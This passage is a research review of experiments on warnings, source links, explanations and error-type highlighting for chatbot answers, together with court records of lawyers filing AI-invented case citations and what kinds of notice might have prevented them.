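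The loss of trust doesn't necessarily contradict Cabrera and colleagues' finding that people with notices relied more on the AI in cases the notices didn't cover, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Cabrera and colleagues compared people who saw the same errors with and without notices, whereas the farming experiment compared an AI that made large errors with one that did not. People could therefore trust an AI more when they learn from a notice that its errors are limited to certain cases, and still trust it less than one with no known weaknesses. For a chatbot that already makes mistakes, the comparison with and without notices is more relevant, at least for users who have noticed those mistakes. Users who haven't are closer to the farmers whose AI was good at both crops, and learning about invented citations might put them off using the chatbot for tasks it does well.

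The farming experiment may exaggerate this risk, because both tasks involved predicting how much water a crop needed, and some participants may have judged the AI on irrigation as a whole. Citing a court case and correcting grammar are less alike, so errors in one may reduce people's trust in the other less. A notice could also state what the chatbot does well, but participants in the farming experiment had already seen a separate error record for each crop, and many still let one crop's record affect how they used the AI for the other.

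## Experiments with warnings, sources and explanations on language-model answers

Unlike a classifier, which gives its user only a label, a language model usually adds a few sentences in support of its answer, and often some links. These can help the user judge the answer or simply make it more convincing. Researchers have tested explanations and links, along with general warnings, but no experiment appears to have tested whether a notice naming error types helps people catch those errors in a chatbot's answers. In one of the two closest experiments, people read a warning about invented evidence. In the other, suspect sentences were coloured by error type.

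### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment designed to separate the effects of explanations and sources. The researchers gave 308 American adults eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each question had been answered correctly by fewer than half of the people in a pilot. Participants saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Two answers came with a paragraph of explanation, two with three links to sources, two with both and two with neither. Participants could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web. The d′ values below are calculated from the two agreement rates.

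| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Some values are below zero because the researchers chose questions whose wrong answers sound plausible, so the differences between rows matter more than the values themselves. Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, and the small rise in d′ could easily be due to chance. Links raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, and this difference was significant.

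The likely reason is that an explanation only gives reasons to believe the answer, while a source lets the reader check it. The researchers had produced the explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct. Participants rated how well the explanations justified the answers at 5.5 out of 7, whether the answer was right or wrong. The links led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, and 45 participants wrote that they had not followed Theta's answer when a page contradicted it.

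Participants opened a link in only 26% of the cases where one was available, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. When they opened one, they accepted 82% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of how well they told right answers from wrong ones) of about 0.6. When they didn't, d′ was about zero. Participants chose whether to open links, so careful readers may account for part of this difference. Because participants still accepted most wrong answers after opening a link, a notice that only tells users to check the source may not be enough. Also telling them to look for the sentence that supports the claim would probably help.

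Links could help less in a real product, where the linked page may not contain the claim. A reader who takes the link itself as proof will miss this error.

Contradictions within an explanation also gave people something to check without outside knowledge. Of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, three contradicted themselves. One put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83% of those with a consistent one. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so the three questions may have differed in other ways, but 19 participants gave contradictions as a reason for disagreeing.

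In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with the real ChatGPT. In 11 cases, people reached the right answer after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of these they had checked its sources. Questioning ChatGPT further helped much less. When participants repeated the tasks with suggested prompts, such as asking ChatGPT how confident it was or why it might be wrong, they gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, though they often became more confident in it.

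### When the reader cannot check

If a problem is too hard for readers to solve and there is nothing to look up, an explanation may be all they have for judging an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They recruited people who had finished high school and showed them problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged whether each of eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1 was correct, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Half of the answers were wrong.

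Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw, respectively, an argument for each answer, arguments for and against it, the model's full reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), or a summary of that trace. The d′ values are again calculated from the two acceptance rates.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | d′ | Found it helpful |
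|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 83% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 72% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 64% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 57% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, 60.4% of judgements were correct both among people who saw arguments for and against an answer and among people who saw the full trace. Those who saw the full trace accepted more answers, both right and wrong, so arguments on both sides are the better choice when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. These figures do not fully support the paper's conclusion that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Each acceptance rate comes from only about 100 judgements, so all the differences in d′ could be due to chance.

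The paper also states that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust, which it defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But in its results, this share was highest when people saw no explanation (47%) and lowest when they saw arguments on both sides (41%). One-sided arguments led people to accept slightly more of the wrong answers and many more of the right ones.

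How helpful people found an explanation did not reliably predict how well they judged the answer. They rated the one-sided argument helpful most often. When they found a full reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgements were correct.

Like a named error type, an argument against an answer gives the reader a particular reason why the answer might be wrong. But such arguments also appear beside correct answers, and these participants could not check whether the arguments were sound.

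### General warnings

The experiment by Bo and colleagues shows why reducing overreliance doesn't necessarily make reliance more appropriate. Its 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their answers. On the logic questions, the advice was wrong half the time. One group saw the advice as the model had written it. The second saw a reminder to verify it, because the model might not know the full context. The third saw highlights on words the model was uncertain about, and the fourth saw an argument that didn't state which answer it supported.

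The table covers the logic questions on which participants had at first disagreed with the advice. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates.

| Form of advice | Adopted right advice | Adopted wrong advice | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| Argument without the answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

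All three changes reduced how often people adopted wrong advice. With highlighting, people rejected 18 more of every 100 pieces of wrong advice, but also 14 more of every 100 pieces of right advice, so most of the change was added caution. Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of right to wrong advice adopted (p = 0.04), and it did not do so for the bean estimates. Bo and colleagues made 12 comparisons of this ratio across both tasks without correcting for their number, so the one positive result may be due to chance.

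Unusually, this experiment tested both a general warning and a signal of the model's confidence. The warning looks better on the logic questions, but the researchers compared each only with unchanged advice and did not compare the two directly. The highlighting was also a crude signal of confidence, because it marked individual words. Words were coloured if the model had given them a probability below about 61%, and more strongly if it was below about 37%. A word can have a low probability because a synonym would fit as well, even when the model's confidence in the fact is high. Participants knew that the colours meant uncertainty but not how the researchers had measured it.

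"Verify" here could only mean working through the problem again, because the researchers had asked participants not to use outside help.

Other evidence on general warnings is less encouraging. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the standard wording in a randomised trial with medical students who used ChatGPT to help diagnose patients. The warning did not change how the students took ChatGPT's advice, according to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (June 2026). The review covers chatbots that organisations such as companies and hospitals offer to the public or their staff. It concludes that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures it covers, and that information about where a system tends to fail looks more promising.

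The second conclusion rests on little evidence. It relies partly on an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that added notices to an AI's answers. The review describes the notices as improving appropriate reliance on all three tasks, but they did not significantly raise overall accuracy on any of them. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that no study compared how people treat different categories of content, such as citations and ordinary statements.

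They usefully distinguish scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two scepticism. A warning can fail because people ignore it, don't bother to check the answer, or check without finding the error. Each problem would need a different solution, but a study that measures only reliance can't show which one occurred.

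### A warning about invented evidence

Distrust of AI and resistance to a particular falsehood also don't always occur together. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested a form of "inoculation", which means warning people about misleading content before they see it. In the first of two experiments, 603 Americans read an article. Most read a one-sided defence of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. The researchers had produced this defence with ChatGPT.

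Before reading the article, one group read a 174-word passage explaining that AI-generated text can be biased or false. Another group saw ChatGPT's notice after the article: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The passage lowered people's general trust in AI-generated information, while the notice had no significant effect on that trust. Neither significantly reduced the article's influence on people's views about economics.

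The second experiment, with 620 people, used a warning closer to a notice that names error types. The passage, now 301 words long, warned that AI tools can invent statistics, quotes and studies and attach them to real or fake experts. The new article contained invented experts and statistics, including a fictitious professor whose research had supposedly found a 30% rise in innovation. As in the first experiment, people who read the warning trusted AI less. The article also influenced them somewhat less, by 0.25 standard deviations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). With about 100 people per group, an experiment would miss a real effect of this size more than half the time, so the result doesn't show that the warning was useless.

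Another group read a 77-word correction after the article. The correction stated that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and summarised criticisms of the theory. It significantly reduced the article's influence, by 0.36 standard deviations, but its effect did not differ significantly from the warning's. The article had no measurable influence on people who received both the warning and the correction.

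The experiment has an important gap as a test of naming error types because it measured what people thought about economics, not whether they believed the professor existed. Someone could doubt the professor and still find the argument plausible. The passage didn't tell people how to check the evidence, and the procedure didn't include a step for checking it. All the article's arguments were misleading, so the experiment can't show whether the warning would also have made people reject sound evidence.

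Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who distrusted the article may have known too little about economics to find its flaws. This is a good argument for notices that describe a type of error and how to check for it, since readers can search for a professor's name without knowing any economics.

### Highlighting by error type

*The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization* (Kamei, Sakata and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest test of error types on language-model answers. In the study, 12 people read GPT-5's answers to questions about a fictional company, then answered three quiz questions on each. They could open the company documents behind the answers and had five minutes for each set of questions. The researchers had planted two types of error in many of the answers: statements that contradicted the documents and statements that had no support in them.

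Each participant used four displays. One had no highlighting, one marked all suspect sentences in a single colour, one used a different colour for each error type, and the last added short explanations of why each sentence was suspect.

| Display | Quiz questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No highlighting | 78.1% |
| One colour | 84.4% |
| A colour for each error type | 87.5% |
| A colour for each error type, with explanations | 86.9% |

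All three kinds of highlighting did significantly better than none. None of the displays included an actual confidence score, but the single colour works like a simple confidence signal, since it shows which sentences to doubt but not why. Comparing two colours with one therefore roughly measures what error types add to such a signal. The second colour added about three percentage points, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.17), and the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a doubling of the odds of a correct answer. People also took about 11% longer with two colours than with one.

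There is good reason to expect the second colour to help somewhat, because readers can find the right figure in the documents when a statement contradicts them, but need another source when the documents don't support it. Participants opened the documents about 12 times per 20 answers when they saw colours for the error types, and 9 times when they also saw explanations. The evidence for this difference is weak, but some participants said the explanations saved them effort or let them answer immediately. Participants also tended to rank the display with explanations most useful, although their quiz results were no better with it.

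The highlighting was much more accurate than a real product's would probably be. GPT-5, which had also generated the answers, flagged all 104 planted errors and only 19 of the 501 sound sentences. In a final round, the researchers deliberately gave half of the answers wrong labels. Participants answered 79% of the quiz questions about those answers correctly, which is about what people achieved without highlighting, and 90% of the questions about the other answers. The two sets of questions were different, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

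### Footer, first-use lesson or tag

Developers could name a model's error types in a footer on every page, a short lesson before first use, or a tag beside a particular claim. No experiment has compared all three, so the table's entries are predictions.

| Placement | Likely effect at first | Likely effect with daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Standing footer | Small, if any | Even smaller as users stop noticing it |
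| First-use lesson | Less trust in AI, and somewhat more resistance to false claims | Fades unless something reminds users of it |
| Tag beside the claim | More errors caught, if the tags are accurate | Depends on how often the tagged claims are wrong |

Habituation is the hardest effect to predict. The online experiments by Kim, Palod, Bo and Spearing and their colleagues each took participants about 8 to 20 minutes, too little time to get used to a message they would see every day in normal use. The results therefore probably show general warnings at their best. Bo and colleagues caution that a fixed reminder may lose its effect through alarm fatigue, as people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded. They suggest it may work best for new users or for tools people use only occasionally. They also cite a classroom study in which a constant warning made students rely less on wrong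 guidance, so a footer won't necessarily fail.

A university's chatbot warned about hallucinations only on its login page, while ChatGPT showed a notice below the box where users type. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025) predicted that users would be less cautious with the university's chatbot. But that chatbot also carried the university's branding, which could make people trust it more, so comparing the two products can't isolate the effect of where the warning appears.

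Naming error types would make a footer more informative, but the footer would still be the same on every answer. A user who asks for a recipe would see the same warning about invented citations as one who asks for case law. After seeing it on many recipes, the user may no longer notice it on an answer that cites cases.

A first-use lesson has more room to explain what an invented citation looks like and how to check one. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* reports that short lessons and prompts of this kind reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. This helps only if true text keeps its credibility. People can still be misled by AI errors after a long course, as a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* found. In the trial, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course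 on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose version contained planted errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Every physician had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much it helped.

A lesson's effects are also likely to fade, as they did for the warehouse managers and drivers described earlier. A lesson may be most useful for teaching people what later tags mean. In the study by Spearing and colleagues, participants who received both an early warning and a later correction resisted the article best, which suggests that the two can reinforce each other. But the researchers told participants that particular arguments were misleading, and a product usually can't identify which of its claims are false.

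Users don't have to remember a tag, but tags can mark correct sentences as errors. In the experiment by Kamei and colleagues, about one sentence in six was wrong, and 85% of the highlighted sentences contained a planted error. If only one sentence in a hundred were wrong and the detector performed equally well, about one highlight in five would mark a real error. Users who keep finding that tagged sentences are correct may start to ignore the tags, much as the warehouse managers came to doubt their aid's alarms.

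Tagging every reference would require no detector, but it makes sense only while a model invents many of them. Once invented references are rare, users could ignore the tag as easily as a footer. A product could instead tag only the references that an automatic search can't find. It would then need to tell users that the untagged references exist but may not support the claim.

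## Deployed systems: the notices users see and the incidents that followed

ChatGPT's standard notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", doesn't describe what a mistake might look like. AI companies describe some error types, but often in places users won't look until something has gone wrong. The best records of what happens when users miss these errors come from courts, where judges have to respond publicly to filings that cite invented cases.

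### Notices in use

Anthropic's help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What’s going on?* warns that Claude may have outdated information about current events and can produce quotes that look authoritative but have no basis in fact. It also advises people who use web search to open the sources Claude cites, because Claude may have left out important context. This comes close to pairing an error type with a check, but the page doesn't mention invented works, blended entities or false reports of actions, and it doesn't explain how to check a quote when there is no link. Its title suggests that its typical reader has already noticed a wrong answer, and someone who believes an invented quote has no reason to look for the page.

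AI companies also publish guidelines for how their models should behave. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to acknowledge uncertainty and to convey no more or less confidence than it has. OpenAI asked its models, in the February 2025 Model Spec, to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. Few users are likely to read these documents, but the guidelines can affect the answers everyone gets. Both passages are about confidence in a particular answer, so a model could follow them fully without ever telling users which kinds of error it tends to make.

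The EU's AI Act requires fuller disclosure for high-risk systems, but to deployers, the organisations that use the system at work. Under Article 13, the provider must give them instructions covering the system's limitations, its accuracy, the known circumstances that can affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people. These are mostly error regions, although a list of error types would fit under "limitations". The instructions need not reach members of the public who see the system's output. The act's list of high-risk uses includes tools that help judges research the law, but it doesn't mention tools for lawyers.

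Judges who write about fake citations often repeat them, so a researcher could copy a fake case from a genuine decision. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal database Lexis has begun to put a box at the top of such decisions, visible to everyone who opens them, warning of "references to unverifiable citations that may be invalid". Lexis can place this notice accurately because a judge has already identified the fakes, whereas a chatbot would have to warn users before anyone had checked its answer.

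### From one case to more than 2,300

In June 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. They had used ChatGPT for research because their legal research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. The case's entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database of court decisions, lists ten instances of invented case law, seven of misrepresented case law and one false quotation.

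The lawyer who did the research testified to having thought that ChatGPT could not be inventing cases. Nearly half of Americans in the Searchlight poll held a similar belief, that a chatbot looks up its answers. A notice saying that ChatGPT can invent cases would have directly contradicted the lawyer's belief, but it might not have been enough. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. A useful notice would also have to tell users to check somewhere other than the chatbot.

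Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. It covers decisions worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. The first figure below comes from Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026), and the third comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. The last comes from Robert (2026), *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

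| Date of count | Decisions in the database | Average added per day since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-December 2025 | 719 | |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | about 5 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | about 5 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | about 3 |

Robert also reports that the quarterly number of cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Delays in finding decisions explain some of the decline. The database grew by 150 entries between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 of its decisions were from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the new entries were for older decisions. The third-quarter figure may therefore still rise. The database's slower growth since October suggests the decline is partly real, though that growth also depends on how quickly Charlotin finds new cases.

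Charlotin credits the fall in 2026 mainly to better models and tools, but earlier models did not improve steadily. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents. About 25% of the early GPT-3.5 models' case citations were invented or had the wrong case name. The figure fell to 1.2% for a 2024 version of GPT-4o but rose to 6.6% for GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 came out in late 2025, so newer models could still explain the fall in 2026. If they do, we can't use the fall to judge whether warnings work.

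Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, counted the American entries for all users, and Vaquill counted those involving lawyers.

| Year of decision | All US entries, counted in July 2026 | US entries involving lawyers, counted in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 so far | 668 | 361 |

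People representing themselves account for 59% of all American entries in Vaquill's count, compared with 39% for lawyers. The pattern is similar in Britain, where Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally finds that 64% of 100 entries involve people representing themselves and 18% involve lawyers or their firms. Lee, a barrister, warns that the list includes suspected and disputed incidents, so an entry does not prove that anyone used AI.

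### Which errors reach the courts

Charlotin's database sorts errors into fabricated material, false quotations, misrepresented material and outdated advice. The table covers the 50 decisions that Charlotin listed for 4 to 17 November 2025. One decision can involve several errors.

| Error in the filing | Closest error type | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented cases, laws or exhibits | Fabrication | 39 |
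| Misrepresented cases, laws or exhibits | Misattribution | 21 |
| False quotations | Misattribution | 16 |
| Repealed law | Stale fact | 2 |

In 32 of the 50 decisions, the filing misquoted or misrepresented something, and 11 of those 32 filings contained no fabrication. Confirming only that every case existed would still have left errors in most of the 50 filings. A notice that warns only about invented cases would leave many users falsely confident in what the AI says about real ones.

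Errors that users can fix by looking up a case's name may be disappearing before other kinds. *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, a student project by Burton, found invented cases or citations in 91% of 342 American entries up to October 2025. The two-week sample had a lower share, 78%, but it is small and international. In February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or misstatements of the law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*).

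The database also includes harmful errors involving outdated information. In *Lewis v. Eagle County Government*, a Colorado lawyer cited a repealed law as well as invented and misrepresented cases, and had to pay $28,000 in fines and costs. A notice such as "This law may have changed. Check that it is still in force" would have addressed the citation of the repealed law, but that was one of nine errors the database lists for the case.

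Blended entities have no category of their own, but Liu and colleagues found a legal version, in which a citation combines the name of one real case with the reference number of another. In a Pennsylvania filing, for example, a lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. Searching for the name or the number alone can lead to a real case, so the user has to check that the two match.

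Fake cases are probably overrepresented in these records because they are easy to prove. An opponent or judge who can't find a case can simply say so, while a misleading summary of a real case may pass as aggressive advocacy. Software also detects fake cases more easily than misleading summaries. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with access to legal databases. It reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but missed 17% of misrepresented cases and 47% of wrong page references. Its overall scores imply that about six in ten of the citations it flagged were false alarms.

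### The invented witnesses

In 2025 Stephen Aarons, a lawyer in Santa Fe, took on the appeal of a man serving a life sentence for murder. He had ChatGPT summarise a computer-generated transcript of the trial and other case materials. The brief he then filed with the New Mexico Supreme Court contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*, the invented material appeared to include statements that the shooter wore dark pants and a white shirt. NetForLawyers, a legal training company, says the brief also attributed made-up testimony to at least one real witness.

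In September 2026 the court fined Aarons $5,000 for contempt and said it would refer the matter to a disciplinary board. A public defender has taken over the appeal.

Aarons told the court of having presumed that ChatGPT would produce "a bulletproof summary". Someone who expects this probably thinks a summary can leave things out but can't add anything. A warning about invented cases would not correct that belief, which differs from the belief that a chatbot looks up cases in a database. One of the judges, C. Shannon Bacon, found it hard to believe that a lawyer could have missed the constant news about AI hallucinations. But much of the news about lawyers has concerned fake citations, and a lawyer could know about those and still trust a summary of a real transcript.

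A more useful notice would have been "Summaries can include people and statements that are not in your document. Search the document for each name." Aarons would have found the nonexistent witnesses within minutes by searching the transcript. The testimony attributed to a real witness would have taken longer to find, because the name would be in the transcript and Aarons would have had to read what that witness said. A confidence score for the whole summary would not have shown which testimony to check.

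Aarons had an incentive to claim ignorance, and the court found that Aarons lacked remorse, so this account of what Aarons believed is not strong evidence. But other lawyers have made similar mistakes with material they supplied. In *United States v. Czartorski*, a lawyer in Kentucky researched the cases, then gave ChatGPT the list and asked it to highlight the favourable arguments. The database records three instances of invented case law and two of misrepresented case law. Someone who thinks chatbots invent cases only when asked to do research would not expect invented cases here.

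### A correction that kept the errors

In January 2026, the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal claims. A day later, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted revising the brief with AI and not checking the citations afterwards, and submitted a correction. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases (Brinsa, 2026, *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*).

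The lawyer may have expected the AI tool to improve the wording without changing the legal content. If so, the notice should have appeared when the tool rewrote a passage containing a citation, and told the lawyer to compare the new sentence with the case. The second mistake is harder to blame on a missing notice, because the defendants had already named the error types and identified the brief that contained them, which is more than any chatbot notice could do. The lawyer seems to have corrected the punctuation without checking the cases again.

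In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon, one side similarly deleted fake cases but left in the statements of law those cases had supposedly supported. According to Vaquill, the court called this a cover-up. A notice that only names invented cases or false quotes may encourage users to do the same, because removing the visible error seems to solve the problem. The notice should instead tell users to find the passage that supports each claim or delete the claim.

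### When users don't know they are using a chatbot

Some fake case citations come from ordinary web searches. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a blog post, quotes a Guardian report about a British prosecutor who cited a nonexistent case in the High Court. The newspaper understood that the case had come from an AI answer generated during a web search. For *Choksi v IPS*, a British case from 2025, Charlotin lists Google's AI Overview as the source of a lawyer's errors.

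Someone who searches the web may reasonably expect to find pages written by other people. Neither a lesson for new chatbot users nor a help page about Claude would reach this person. A tag on the AI answer itself could, especially if it appeared beside the case name and linked to a database of real cases.

Courts usually rely on each side to check the other's citations, but this can fail too. *This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario* (Amir, June 2026) reported that a judge had removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI. Lawyers who don't check their own sources are unlikely to check their opponent's more carefully. If neither side checks, the judge becomes the first person to look up the cases, which is a poor substitute for a warning before filing.

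### Do the court cases show that naming errors fails?

Lawyers have heard about invented cases for more than three years and still file them, which might suggest that naming an error type doesn't work. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls hoping that publicity about the first widely reported case would "inoculate" other lawyers, and calls that hope naive. Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, notes that the problem has persisted despite court orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

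Some individual cases support this conclusion. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had learned that one filing cited a made-up precedent. The lawyer promised that it would not happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*. This lawyer, at least, repeated the error despite already knowing about it as clearly as any notice could have explained it.

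But the database can't show how many other lawyers changed their behaviour, because a lawyer who reads about *Mata*, looks up every citation and removes a fake one leaves no court record. The number of incidents can therefore rise even if warnings work. Suppose 10,000 lawyers use a chatbot to draft briefs and 1% cite a fake case, giving 100 incidents. If 100,000 lawyers later use one and warnings have reduced the share to 0.3%, there would be 300 incidents, which is 700 fewer than without the warnings.

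AI use has grown, though the available figures don't show by how much. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The number of American entries involving lawyers grew much faster, from 207 in all of 2025 to 361 in just over nine months of 2026. The survey doesn't measure how often people used AI or whether they used it to write briefs, so heavier use could explain part of the difference.

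People are also looking harder for fake citations. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that lawyers have learned they can recover the cost of challenging an opponent's filing containing AI errors. This gives them a financial reason to report errors they might once have ignored.

We also don't know which notices most of these lawyers saw. Vaquill found that about 80% of the database's American entries involving lawyers list no tool. Of the 117 that do, about 57 list ChatGPT or a GPT model and 30 to 40 list a product made for lawyers. All of these lawyers may have heard about fake cases through news stories and ethics courses, but that is different from seeing a reminder beside a citation they are about to use. The database is therefore better evidence about general publicity than about tags.

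Incentives also affect whether lawyers check their filings. Among the American entries that involve lawyers and give a dollar figure, the median payment was $3,000. Suppose checking a brief takes two hours of a lawyer's time, worth $600, and the lawyer cares only about a $3,000 fine. Checking then saves money only if the lawyer would otherwise have more than a 20% chance of citing a fake case and getting caught. Real lawyers also risk their licence, their reputation and their client's case, and the largest payment in Vaquill's count was over $110,000. Some still take the risk to save time, and Liu and colleagues cite several disputes in which lawyers blamed a lack of time for their failure to check.

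A notice could still help these lawyers check citations faster if it linked to the right page of the cited case. That would save more time than another statement that AI can be wrong. Courts can change the incentives directly. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each, suspended them from practising before it for six months and imposed a two-year certification requirement on their firm.

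Warnings are more likely to help people who represent themselves, because more of them may not know that AI can invent cases. Liu and colleagues cite court decisions which found that these people are often unaware of this. They also lack access to the databases that lawyers pay for. A notice for them would have to name the error and point to a free way of checking for it, such as CourtListener, an archive of American court opinions run by the nonprofit Free Law Project. That would help them find out whether a case exists, but they might still struggle to judge whether it supports their argument.

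The source of the check matters too. In *Smith v. Santander*, an Indiana case, a man representing himself knew that the court doubted his citations and got permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index". The index was supposed to verify the citations but turned out to contain more invented material. His method of checking failed, much as the lawyers' method did in *Mata* when they submitted copies generated by ChatGPT.

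Members of New Mexico's committee on AI in the courts are writing separate guidelines for lawyers, people who represent themselves and court staff, according to KANW (2026), a local radio station.

The court cases are good evidence that people who know about an error type don't always check for it. They don't show how often knowing about it helps. Finding that out would require comparing similar users who did and did not see a notice, and counting both the errors they caught and the errors they filed.

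### Incidents outside the courts

Outside the courts, nobody keeps a comparable record, and it is often harder to establish that AI caused an error. In June 2026, Techdirt published a complaint from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. The EFF attributed this to AI-generated news. The errors worked much like blended entities, although the people were invented. A reader who looked up the EFF would have found a real group that comments on such subjects, and only a search for the person's name on the EFF's own site would have exposed the error.

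*Writer of media newsletter recapping media newsletters suspended after errors* (Tani, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the media site Mediaite suspended the writer of One Sheet, a newsletter that summarises other newsletters. The errors included made-up quotes and information attributed to the wrong source, and they raised questions about the use of AI. If AI was responsible, a general warning about false facts would not have covered the misattributions, because a story can be true but credited to the wrong newsletter. Someone who summarises a dozen similar sources also needs to check where each item came from.

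People may also overlook fabrication when a tool seems only to copy. *New sources of inaccuracy* cites research in which OpenAI's Whisper, a speech-to-text system, added invented content to transcripts of medical conversations. A doctor might expect a transcript to contain misheard words, but not sentences that nobody spoke. A notice could tell the doctor to check any statement that would affect treatment against the recording, if one still exists.

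In many of these incidents, the person who needed the warning was not the person using the AI. Readers of News-USA Today saw an article, and a doctor who opens a patient's file sees a transcript that a colleague may have made. They won't see a notice shown inside the AI product unless whoever publishes or files the text includes it.
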